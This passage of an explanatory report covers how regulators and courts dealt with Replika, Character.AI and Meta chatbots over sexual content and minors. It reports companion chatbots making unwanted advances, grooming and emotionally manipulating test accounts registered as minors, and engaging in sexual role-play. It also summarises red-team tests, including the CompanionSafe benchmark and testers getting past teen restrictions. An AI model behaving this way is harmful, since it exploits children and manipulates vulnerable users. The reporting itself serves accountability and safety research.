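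The Garante lifted the block on 22 June 2023, subject to conditions. According to *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), these included a clearer privacy policy, an age gate on every registration page and a waiting period to prevent refused minors from simply entering another birth date. Luka also had to submit plans for keeping under-18s out and for letting users report inappropriate replies. The age gate still relied only on users declaring their own age.

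### The removal of erotic role-play

Luka also removed erotic role-play in February 2023, in Italy and elsewhere. The Garante's order had not required this. It stopped the whole service, only for people in Italy, and set no rule about sexual content.

Many users took the change as the loss of a partner. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that users felt their companion had lost its identity, as if a different character had replaced it. Users who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn the old companion and to think less of the new one. Further experiments supported the link between a change of identity and a sense of loss.

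The explanation fits how these products work, because a new model or filter can change how a companion replies while its name, face and saved history stay the same. A user who has written to it every day for a year then finds that it refuses requests it used to accept, or changes the subject. This may have been especially hard for people who had first gone to Replika because they were lonely or anxious.

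*Близость по запросу* (Кулецкая, 2026), a column for the Russian radio station Kommersant FM, describes a more recent study that analysed more than 1,000 Reddit discussions of Replika and surveyed 600 Americans who used it. Users who found their companion more caring and responsive rated their own well-being higher, but also worried more that they could not control the relationship. The survey can't show that a warm chatbot causes either feeling, but it suggests that the people who get the most from a companion also have the most reason to fear an update.

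Luka partly reversed the removal within two months. On 31 March 2023 it told the Garante that sexual conversations were available to users who had been active on 1 February, but not to anyone who joined later. This let existing customers keep a feature they had paid for and formed relationships around. But it was a flawed way to protect minors, because the users who kept sexual chat had joined before the Garante forced Luka to introduce an age gate. Luka argued that all adult content had been behind a paywall, out of minors' reach. However, a minor may have access to a payment card, and users of the free version had also complained of sexual comments.

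Luka promised a stricter arrangement for Italy. Once the service reopened there, it would offer a free version and a paid version with romantic but no sexual content, and it would treat the payment card as an additional age check.

Adult users' distress is a reason to change the rules more carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving sexual chat open to minors. An operator could announce a change in advance, explain it, and let adults who pass an age check keep the feature. Luka could not have done this quickly in February 2023, because it had no reliable record of which users were adults. An operator that checks ages from the start can restrict minors without disrupting adults' relationships.

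### The fine of 2025

The Garante completed its investigation on 10 April 2025. Its press release of 19 May, *AI* (2025), gives the fine as €5 million. The Garante had sent Luka the charges in February 2024, and Luka had neither answered them nor asked for a hearing. The decision judged Replika as it had been on 2 February 2023, and found three sets of infringements:

- Luka had not identified a legal ground for each use of personal data, including the use of data to develop its language model.
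- Its privacy policy was incomplete, misleading in places and available only in English.
- It had no measures to keep minors out of a service that it said was for adults.

The third finding shows how data protection law can require an age check. Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the data it needs for its purpose. Luka's stated purpose was to serve adults, so it did not need minors' data. Without age checks, it collected their data anyway, which broke the rule. The Garante added that the lack of an agreed European standard for age checks did not excuse Luka from having them.

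The Garante dropped one charge, that Luka had broken the rules on minors' consent. It accepted that Replika was not offered to minors, so Luka did not need a legal ground for processing their data. This is hard to reconcile with the Garante's 2023 order, which cited terms that allowed 13- to 17-year-olds to use the app with permission. The Garante also did not decide whether the grounds Luka later named were valid. These were contract for the conversations and legitimate interest for developing the model. It found an infringement because Luka had not identified its grounds in time.

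### What data protection law can reach

The Garante could act under the GDPR without waiting for a law on chatbots or deciding which replies were too sexual. It could stop the service first and investigate afterwards. It could also act against an American company, because the GDPR applies to firms that offer services to people in the EU.

The block also led Luka to introduce an age gate by the end of March 2023, two years before the final decision and fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes a similar effect on ChatGPT, to which OpenAI added an age check and an opt-out from training within weeks of a temporary Italian ban. The article calls the later fine against OpenAI the only final GDPR decision about the period when generative AI reached the public, but this overlooks the Replika decision.

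None of the infringements in the Replika decision concerned what the chatbot said to adults. If Luka had written a proper privacy policy and kept minors out, it could have kept selling erotic role-play, and Replika could have kept making advances to adults who had told it to stop, without breaching any provision the Garante applied. The 2023 order had also cited Article 9 of the GDPR, which gives extra protection to data about a person's sex life, but the Garante left that article out of its later charges.

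Consumer law comes closer to addressing these problems. In January 2025, three American advocacy groups filed a complaint about Replika with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive business practices. According to IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*, they accused Luka of marketing the app deceptively and designing it to make users emotionally dependent.

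Another weakness of the GDPR is that the right to enforce it can move to another country. If a company has its main European office in one member state, that state's authority normally leads cross-border cases. In March 2026, on appeal from OpenAI, a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that the Garante had imposed on the company over ChatGPT (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), Ireland's authority had become lead regulator in February 2024, nine months before the Garante reached its decision. The court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law.

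Luka made a similar argument in 2023, telling the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands where some of its staff made decisions about data. The Garante rejected this because Luka gave no company name, address or documents, and its own terms described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The judgment on OpenAI would help Luka only if it could prove that the Dutch establishment existed before 10 April 2025.

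### The age check and the appeal

When the Garante tested Replika again in April 2025, it found that the age check still had serious gaps. A child who had registered with a false birth date could later enter the real one in their profile and keep their access. Users could get round the 24-hour wait after a refusal. During conversations, the software reacted only when a user stated unambiguously that they were under 18, and then it just asked them to confirm that they were over 18. This last fault matters most for a companion chatbot, because minors may mention school or their parents many times without stating their age.

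The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct these faults and 60 days to report what it had done. Its published decisions do not show whether Luka complied, so the reliability of Replika's age check at the end of 2026 remains uncertain. Replika's rules on sexual chat may also have changed since 2023, when Luka told the Garante that it allowed sexual conversations for users active before February of that year and romantic content for other paying customers.

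Luka's appeal against the fine appears unresolved. The Garante lists it as pending in a note to the press release, and the Replika decision is still on its website. By contrast, the Garante has replaced the text of its OpenAI decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), with a notice saying that it has temporarily removed the text because of the Rome judgment.

In May 2025 the Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka develops and trains the model behind Replika. It asked Luka what kinds of personal data it uses, how it assessed the risks, and whether it removes or disguises people's identities. The inquiry could settle whether Luka had valid legal grounds for using the data, a question the 2025 decision left open.

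## Character.AI: user-made characters, filters and the exclusion of minors

Character.AI's users write its characters and publish them for everyone else, whereas Replika gives each customer one companion, which Luka designs and the customer adjusts. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI's operator, Character Technologies, in 2021. By 2025 the service had about 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026).

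### Writing and publishing a character

Users make a character by filling in a form that requires only a name and a greeting. They can add a description, a longer definition of how the character should behave, and a tagline that helps others find it. The software gives this text to the company's language model as instructions for the character. The character is public unless its creator chooses otherwise.

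Making a character takes minutes and no programming, so the number of characters grows quickly. Between April and August 2025, Kieserman and colleagues collected 5,761,412 characters, too many for Character Technologies to have read them all. They were made by 337,863 people, or about 17 each.

Character.AI could still have reviewed the most popular characters, though. A small team could read a few thousand personas by hand, and those would cover much of what people use. The typical character in the collection had exchanged 733 messages with users, but half of the 1,468 most popular English-language characters had exchanged more than 28.8 million each. Those roughly 730 characters account for at least 21 billion messages.

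Responsibility for a bad reply is harder to settle. Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 Reddit posts by users of the site, who variously blamed the company, the character's creator and the person chatting. Some creators put a disclaimer in the greeting because they could not fully control what their character would write. The researchers point out that the company's own model writes the replies, whereas a social network hosts what its users write.

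### Controls from creation to removal

The controls start when a user submits a character. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that the form rejects some text by keyword, such as slurs. But they also found a character whose description called it a paedophile, and it was still there several months after they reported it. In 2025, ParentsTogether Action, an American campaign group, published a test character that went live immediately, with no sign of a review. A better keyword list would help only a little, because a word like "flirty" is enough to set up a romance and no company would ban it.

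Developers can also train the model on many conversations in which a character turns down a sexual request or changes the subject, so that it tends to do the same. This makes explicit replies less likely, but it can conflict with the need to stay in character. A model playing a possessive gangster, for example, would break character if it politely declined to flirt.

An output filter then checks what the model has written. On Character.AI it could cut off a reply halfway through, as Reddit users complained.

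In December 2024, Character.AI added a separate model for teenagers. *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*, a news report from that month, describes tighter limits on romantic content, more aggressive blocking of suggestive replies, and the blocking of user messages meant to elicit them. Minors could also no longer edit a character's replies. But the company relied on users' self-declared ages to decide who got this model.

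As a last resort, the company can remove a character after someone reports it. That requires someone to see the problem and object, but the conversations are private, and a teenager who enjoys a sexual role-play has little reason to report it. If the company removes a character, anyone can write a similar one in a few minutes.

### How a conversation drifts

A filter that judges one reply at a time can miss a conversation that becomes explicit in small steps. For example, one reply between two adult characters may contain a compliment, a later one a hand on the arm, and a later one a kiss. Other replies, such as "Yes, I'd like that," can be harmless or sexual depending on the message they answer.

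A filter that checks only the latest reply can also miss the user's age. If a girl mentions in her fifth message that she is 13 and the romance begins at the two hundredth, the filter can't detect that it involves a child. The operator can have the filter check the whole conversation, but this takes more computing power and creates more chances for error.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much conversation length matters. It tested ten language models as companions, though not Character.AI itself. A second model played the user in 1,300 scenarios, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm, and tried to draw out a particular bad behaviour. The companion model was not told what the test was about. A third model judged each conversation, and its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with human judges' on a sample.

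On average, 9.8% of conversations failed when the companion replied once. The rate rose to 19.7% with three replies, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. With seven replies, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 5.4% of conversations and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in 57.9%, so an operator's choice of model matters at least as much as the length of the conversation.

Of the seven-reply conversations that failed, 16% went wrong at the first reply, 40% at the second or third, 28% at the fourth or fifth, and 16% at the sixth or seventh. A test that looks only at the first reply therefore misses most failures. Among conversations that were still acceptable, the risk per reply was about 6% at the second and third replies and 3% at the sixth and seventh, so the figures don't show each reply being riskier than the last. Longer conversations failed more often largely because they gave the model more chances to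 fail. The risk may still rise within particular models, because the models most prone to failure fail early and the later figures come mostly from the more reliable ones. Seven replies is also a very short conversation for a companion chatbot.

These rates cover all 13 categories of harm. One category, sexual misconduct, includes unwanted advances, persisting after the user objects, sexual conversations involving minors, making explicit material, and making light of coercion. It excludes education and clinical discussion. The category is too broad to measure danger to minors, because it counts both an adult's consensual erotica and advances on a child. For the five safest models, the average failure rate was 6.4% across a group of nine categories that includes sexual misconduct, and 9.5% across four categories that concern the relationship itself, such as manipulation and control.

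### Why filters block sex education and fiction

A filter gives each reply a score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more of the explicit replies but also more of the acceptable ones. These include sex education, because an answer about contraception uses many of the same words as an erotic scene, and fiction, because a story can describe an assault in order to condemn it. A human reader can usually tell the difference from the purpose of the passage, which the filter can only estimate.

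Even a fairly accurate filter can block more acceptable replies than bad ones if bad ones are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 replies break the rules, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 2% of the rest. It will block 90 bad replies and 198 acceptable ones.

Real filters can do much worse on difficult cases. Liao and colleagues trained a filter specifically for companions, and it wrongly flagged 27% of the acceptable conversations in their test. Those conversations were unusually hard to judge because the researchers had cut them off just before the companion misbehaved. The researchers also scored filters from 0 to 100 on identifying sexual misconduct, with points lost for both misses and false alarms. Their own filter scored 64, and three existing filters given the same rules scored 44, 19 and 0. Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model working from written instructions, scored highest,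 at 76. Each score is based on few examples, and a filter lost points if it spotted a problem but named the wrong category.

Some Reddit posters in Kieserman and colleagues' study described Character.AI characters that turned sexual without warning, even in family stories. Far more posters wanted fewer restrictions, and one complained that the filter now blocked cuddling and kissing. Such blocking annoys adults, but it may be more serious for a teenager who can't get an answer about contraception or an abusive boyfriend.

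### Tests with accounts posing as minors

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) reports the most detailed test of Character.AI before it excluded minors. The group worked with Heat Initiative, another campaign organisation. Adult researchers created accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. Each account gave the child's age, except the 12-year-old's, which gave her age as 13, the site's minimum.

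For each child, they picked ten popular characters that might appeal to them. They held a 15-minute conversation with each of the 50 characters, stating the child's age within the first five minutes. They then held further conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with the 26 characters that contributed ideas of their own. In total, they held at least 76 conversations, lasting about 50 hours.

The researchers counted every reply with harmful content as one instance, however long it was, and sorted the instances into five categories.

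| Category | Harmful replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | 15% |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% |
| Total | 669 | 100% |

*Shares do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.*

Replies in the sexual category averaged one every ten minutes. They ranged from flirting and excessive praise to simulated sexual acts, and the character was an adult in all of these conversations.

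The figure does not measure how often an ordinary teenager would meet such replies, because the researchers chose lively characters and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. One long scene could produce dozens of instances, so the 296 replies might come from a few characters or from many. But the test is strong evidence that the company's controls failed repeatedly. The accounts were registered as belonging to minors, the researchers repeated the age in the chat, and the company had introduced its teenage model months earlier. A better age check would not have prevented these failures, because the service already had the right age range.

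Common Sense Media reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2025, working with Stanford Brainstorm, a university mental health laboratory. Its *AI Companions Decoded* reports that testers easily got past both the age limits on companion apps and Character.AI's restrictions for teenagers.

### Intimate characters and characters written as children

The characters help explain these results. Kieserman and colleagues examined the descriptions of the 1,468 popular characters and a random sample of 1,000 in English. They counted a character as intimate if its description set up or hinted at a romantic or sexual relationship with the user.

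| Feature of the description | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Imbalance of power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| School setting | 20% | 14% |

A typical example is a mafia boss or a chief executive who takes an interest in the user. The researchers compare these set-ups to popular romance novels, and think many users are writing a story rather than looking for a lasting partner. But the set-ups are only descriptions, and the study did not examine the conversations that followed.

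Some of the characters are children. Kieserman and colleagues found that only 23% of the popular descriptions and 16% of the random ones stated an age. Among those that did, 21% of the popular descriptions and 28% of the random ones included a character aged 13 to 17, and 4% in each group included one under 13. Characters aged 13 to 17 therefore appeared in about 5% of all popular descriptions and 4% of all random ones. The true share is probably higher, since a character in a school story may be a teenager without the description giving an age. Still, these data do not support the paper's statement, in its discussion, that an "overwhelming majority" of characters were explicitly coded as underage.

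If the random sample is typical, even 4% would be roughly 250,000 of the characters collected. Many may be innocent, because teenagers like characters of their own age. But nothing in the form stops an adult from writing a child character and giving it flirtatious traits, and the researchers also found descriptions that paired a minor with an adult. They did not establish how often characters written as children behave sexually. Excluding minors from the service does not stop adults from creating such characters.

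### The Garcia case and the question of speech

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Google had rehired the founders that summer and licensed the company's technology. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of conversation with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the suit alleged that the chatbot had cultivated an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship with him and encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

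Two Texas families sued that December. One mother alleged that the service had exposed her 11-year-old daughter to sexualised content for two years. The other family's case concerned a 17-year-old who had harmed himself.

Character Technologies asked the Florida court to dismiss Garcia's case on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. It argued that courts had rejected similar claims against the makers of songs, films and games, and that its users had a right to receive the characters' messages. Garcia replied that a program's output is not any person's expression.

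Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed on 21 May 2025. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. She thought the defendants had compared chatbots with other media without explaining why words generated by a language model are expressive. She also let Garcia claim that the app was a defective product because of its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not because of the ideas in the conversations.

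Conway declined to end the case before hearing evidence, and could have reached a different view later. She did not rule that chatbot output has no constitutional protection, though some commentary read her decision that way. The question is hard for Character.AI because people write part of what its users read. A creator's persona looks much like ordinary fiction, but no person composes or chooses the replies that the model generates from it.

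No higher court will resolve the question in this case, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and the families in related suits, on undisclosed terms. No jury considered whether the sexual allegations were true or whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the first chatbot harm case by a state. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Kentucky relies on its consumer data law, among others, and alleges that weak age checks and ineffective filters exposed children to sexually explicit material. It also accuses the company of misleading parents by presenting the service as safe for minors. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports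 that Kentucky wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged violations. Claims about misleading parents may be easier to pursue than claims about the chatbots' replies, because they concern the company's own statements.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, with the families' suits still pending, Character Technologies announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit gradually, Fortune (2025) reported. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said of the effects of long, open-ended chats, "We don't know whether they're good or bad" (Deccan Herald).

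Character.AI introduced age prediction to find minors who had given a false birth date. *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a news report on the announcement, describes a model that estimates users' ages from the kinds of characters they choose and other data from the site and third parties. Adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company.

A user's choice of character is probably weak evidence of their age. A fifth of the popular characters in Kieserman and colleagues' study had a school setting, and many others came from anime and video games, which adults also enjoy.

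Character.AI replaced chat for minors with Stories and tools for making videos. *Character.AI launches Stories for teens after banning them from chats* (Roth, 2025) describes Stories as a structured format, like a choose-your-own-adventure book. This format should limit drift into unsuitable content, because users have less freedom to steer the plot and episodes don't continue indefinitely as a chatbot relationship can, but it does not by itself guarantee that the text is suitable.

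There is little public evidence on whether the ban worked. The most detailed criticism comes from a coalition of state attorneys general, who have an interest in finding fault. In October 2026 they told a court that the ban applied only to users whom the company correctly identified as minors, that users could get around it, and that it did not cover Stories, according to Bot Mutiny. They also cited company records showing 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, of which 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. The company could restrict those accounts immediately. Finding minors among the other 19.5 million is harder, and there appears to be no public figure for how many it found or for its age model's error rate.

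There is no reliable data on where the excluded minors went. Some may have stopped using companions, while others may have lied about their age or moved to services with fewer rules. Kieserman and colleagues warn that heavy restrictions could drive users to less regulated platforms, but they did not measure this.

The attorneys general were addressing the bankruptcy court where Character Technologies had filed for protection from its creditors on 12 October 2026, blaming legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the service would keep running while the company looked for a buyer, and that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. The states want any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats and to check ages by more than self-declaration.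 They warned that without such terms a new owner could reverse the ban, because the company had adopted it voluntarily.

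## Meta: written rules on romantic talk with children

Character.AI's characters flirted with accounts registered to minors despite the company's limits on romantic content for teenagers. Meta's written rules, by contrast, allowed its chatbots to talk romantically with children. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) made the rules public on 14 August 2025.

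Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and offers its general-purpose chatbot, Meta AI, in all three. Nearly a billion people used it each month by May 2025, according to a letter the South Carolina Attorney General published (2025). Meta AI can also take on personas, some written by Meta, that chat by text, send selfies and hold live voice conversations.

### What the standards allowed

The rules, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", were more than 200 pages long. According to Horwitz, who wrote the story, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. Staff and contractors who built and trained the company's chatbots used the rules to decide which replies were acceptable.

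eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* reports that one section of Meta's written rules covered users who describe themselves as children. The section allowed "romantic or sensual" conversation with these users and replies that praised a child's looks. It prohibited describing sexual acts to a child during role-play and describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

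Meta therefore drew the main line between romance and explicit description. This was a poor place to draw it, because the rule allowed a chatbot to take most of the small steps from one to the other with a child. The age limit of 13 in the other rule was also odd. Instagram and Facebook don't admit children under 13, so the rule mainly protected children who weren't allowed to use those platforms.

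Some parents and experts in Yu and colleagues' study accepted romantic role-play for teenagers, but only with conditions. A general permission for "sensual" talk with children goes well beyond what they accepted.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. His account is hard to reconcile with the document's approval by three departments, whose reviewers should have read a section about children with particular care, even in a 200-page document. Meta declined to release the revised version, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted passages.

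### From a rulebook to a model's replies

A written content standard usually pairs each rule with sample messages and replies marked acceptable or unacceptable. The examples matter more than the rule because people disagree about what "sensual" means, and a reviewer with hundreds of replies to judge will compare each one with the most similar example. Reviewers grade the model's replies or pick the better of two, and the company then adjusts the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. The model can learn the pattern of the reviewers' judgments without being given the rule.

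In a common version of this method, a second program learns from the reviewers' choices to score replies. The difference between two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a reviewer prefers the first to the second. Suppose the model writes two replies to a teenager, one that flirts and one that changes the subject. If the standard allows both, reviewers may find the flirtatious reply livelier and choose it in 70 of 100 comparisons, so it scores 0.85 higher. If the standard forbids flirting with minors, they might choose it in only 5 of 100, mostly by mistake, so it scores 2.94 lower. Training moves the model towards high-scoring replies, so a wrong example can make it favour a reply it would otherwise avoid.

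Testing may not catch the mistake. If testers judge replies by the same standard, they will pass the flirtatious one.

Meta's standards described permitted replies, not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" ones. That distinction matters less once a company also trains its chatbots to be engaging, because training can push the model towards whichever permitted replies users like most. Hasnain's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* quotes earlier reporting that Meta had loosened its limits, including by adding an exemption to its ban on explicit content, under pressure from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to make the chatbots as engaging as possible.

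Meta has long experience moderating users' posts, where "acceptable" means that the company will leave a post up, but for a chatbot it means that the company's own product may write the words. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School drew this distinction when Reuters asked about the standards, and was puzzled that Meta would let its chatbots generate some of the material.

Deleting a passage from the standards doesn't change a model Meta has already trained. Meta would also have to correct the reviewers' earlier verdicts and retrain the model, or block the replies in the meantime with new instructions or an output filter. Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, calls such documents some of the best available evidence of how a system can be expected to behave, and wants companies to be more open about them. Tests of Meta's chatbots had already shown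 that these documents are better evidence of what a company intends than of what its chatbots do.

### Tests with minors' accounts and celebrity voices

The Wall Street Journal published its tests of Meta's chatbots in April 2025, in *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users*. According to TechSpot, reporters spent months talking to the chatbots and interviewed people who knew Meta's internal operations. They used accounts registered to minors as well as adults, and found that both Meta AI and user-made characters would take part in sexual role-play, including with users who said they were minors.

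Some of these conversations used the voices of actors, including John Cena, Kristen Bell and Judi Dench. Meta's contracts with the actors restricted such use (Fortune, 2025). A famous voice probably makes a chatbot more appealing to children.

*Meta's Digital Companions Will Talk Sex With Users* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that Meta staff in several departments worried that the company, in its rush to make its AI personas popular, was giving them the ability to engage in sexual fantasy.

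Meta objected that the tests were contrived and did not reflect how people used its products. It estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of the replies its chatbots sent to under-18s over 30 days.

The objection is fair about frequency, because the results, like those of ParentsTogether Action's test of Character.AI, can't be turned into a rate. But Meta's figure of 0.02% is one reply in 5,000. If a million teenagers each received 100 replies a month, they would get 20,000 sexual replies in total. These would be unevenly spread, so a small group of teenagers might receive many of them. Meta's figure was also for sexual content, so it may have left out romantic replies, which its standards allowed.

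The objection is a weak defence of the safeguards. Meta had the testers' registered ages, so a failure of age assurance can't explain the results from accounts registered to minors. Teenagers also push at limits out of curiosity, much as the reporters did. The leaked standards weaken the objection further, because they permitted Meta's chatbots to talk romantically with children. The sexually explicit replies, however, broke even these lenient rules if the standards were already in force during the tests.

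Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play and sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. But it left the permission for romantic talk in its standards for more than three months after the article appeared.

### Political pressure and new rules

Senators wrote to Zuckerberg within three days of the article. Their letter, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), accused Meta of putting profit ahead of children's safety. State attorneys general followed in May with their own letter, which the South Carolina Attorney General published.

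The leak in August brought a stronger reaction. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day and asked Meta for drafts of the standards and the names of those responsible. Later that month, 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would hold them accountable for harm to children. In September the Federal Trade Commission included Meta in an inquiry into companion chatbots. Senator Edward Markey had already written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, and his office published a new letter complaining that Meta had not revised the rules until the press exposed them. The complaint is right except that Meta revised the rules before publication, after a reporter asked about them.

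At the end of August 2025 Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers. It also restricted teenagers to a smaller group of characters. Guidelines for contractors, which Business Insider obtained that autumn, forbade romantic role-play if the user was a minor or had asked the chatbot to play one. They still allowed a chatbot to discuss abuse, so a teenager could ask for help.

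The new guidelines bar romantic talk with children altogether, whereas the leaked standards allowed it up to the description of sexual acts. The new rule is easier for reviewers to apply because they no longer have to decide how sensual a reply may be. It also gives a model less opportunity to drift from romance into sexual content. However, a cautious model may refuse to write a harmless love story or answer a question about a first date.

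In October 2025 Meta said it would limit teenagers' Instagram accounts to content similar to that of a film rated PG-13, the American rating that warns parents of material unsuitable for under-13s, and extended the limit to AI chats (Fortune, 2025). The rating is a loose guide for chatbots. It helps with sexual description, but a PG-13 film can contain a love story without its characters courting the viewer, so whether a chatbot may act as a 15-year-old's boyfriend has to be settled by the separate ban on romantic role-play.

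### The pause on characters and parental controls

Meta also announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to block individual AI characters or turn off private chats with them altogether. In January 2026, before those controls were ready, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until it had a new version with parental controls. The suspension covered accounts with a teenager's birth date and accounts that Meta, using age prediction, judged to belong to teenagers.

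The pause removed ready-made romantic partners, but teenagers could still use Meta AI, and Meta relied on its new rules and training to handle their requests for romance. The pause also did not apply to teenagers whom Meta's systems mistook for adults. It is unclear whether Meta had restored the characters by December 2026.

Meta has since given parents more oversight of Meta AI. In July 2026 it announced that it would alert parents if a teenager's chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). On 5 October it brought parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics their child has asked about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). The list goes back seven days (CoRRiENTE, *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に*, 2026).

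Showing parents only the topics is a reasonable compromise, since a teenager may have good reasons to keep a question about sex or an abusive parent private. But a parent who saw only a topic such as "relationships" would not know whether the child had asked for advice or the chatbot had begun to flirt. Supervision also works only if the parent uses it and the child has given their true age.

### New Mexico's case

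New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms. The state's court filings later included internal messages in which Meta's safety staff objected to chatbots that could engage in romantic and sexual talk. Meta said the state had chosen the messages selectively, and that they showed Zuckerberg wanted explicit companions kept from younger users. At trial in May 2026, Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, testified about how adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions.

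In March 2026, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta under New Mexico's consumer protection law. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to pay another $567 million and change its products. Most of the case concerned Facebook and Instagram as social networks, but the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) included two rules for chatbots. Meta must prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. It must also prevent adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor.

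Meta presented evidence that teenagers often get around its safety tools, yet claimed to be surprised that they did not use chatbots as intended. Biedscheid found such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". He was answering an argument Meta made at trial, but his reasoning is also relevant to Meta's earlier objection to the press tests.

Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager* (2026) objects to the whole ruling, arguing that judges don't understand the trade-offs in designing software and that some of the orders interfere with speech. This objection has little practical force against the first chatbot rule, since Meta had already adopted much the same policy. It is stronger against the second, because a ban on "discussing" sexual interactions with minors could, if Meta applied it literally, stop an adult survivor from talking about childhood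 abuse or a parent from asking how grooming works.

The scope of the rules is also uncertain. The judgment applies them to "Meta's artificial intelligence chatbots", but elsewhere limits the court's orders to Facebook and Instagram and excludes WhatsApp, where Meta AI is also available. It doesn't mention the separate Meta AI app. Enforcement depends on knowing who is under 18. Biedscheid considered this fairly easy for users near that age, because they have identity documents and a long record of online activity. If Meta believes a user is a minor but can't estimate an exact age, it must treat them as a minor until they prove otherwise.

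Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the rules apply only in New Mexico and came with no deadline, and that Meta said it would appeal. The rules last five years, but an appeal pauses that period if Meta posts a bond.

Later in August, Meta agreed to a settlement of up to $18 billion with 52 attorneys general, subject to court approval. It includes stronger age checks and an independent auditor, but no ban on romantic chatbot conversations with minors. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, called that omission a weakness (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). Torrez was already drafting state bills that would cover chatbots (Fortune, 2026). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called chatbots a "comparable concern" to social media (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots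 offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

Outside New Mexico, the ban on romantic talk with minors depends largely on Meta's own policy, which the company can change, although some states have their own chatbot laws. In New Mexico, Meta must report its progress to the court every six months. A report is due on 31 December 2026 unless an appeal has suspended the order.

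## OpenAI: age prediction, the shelved erotica mode and a version for teenagers

Meta tightened its rules on chatbot romance with children only after reporters and senators objected. In 2025, OpenAI announced a different plan for ChatGPT, which was to sort users by age, give adults more freedom, including erotica, and put tighter limits on teenagers. By December 2026, it had introduced the limits on teenagers but not the erotica.

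### Promise and delay

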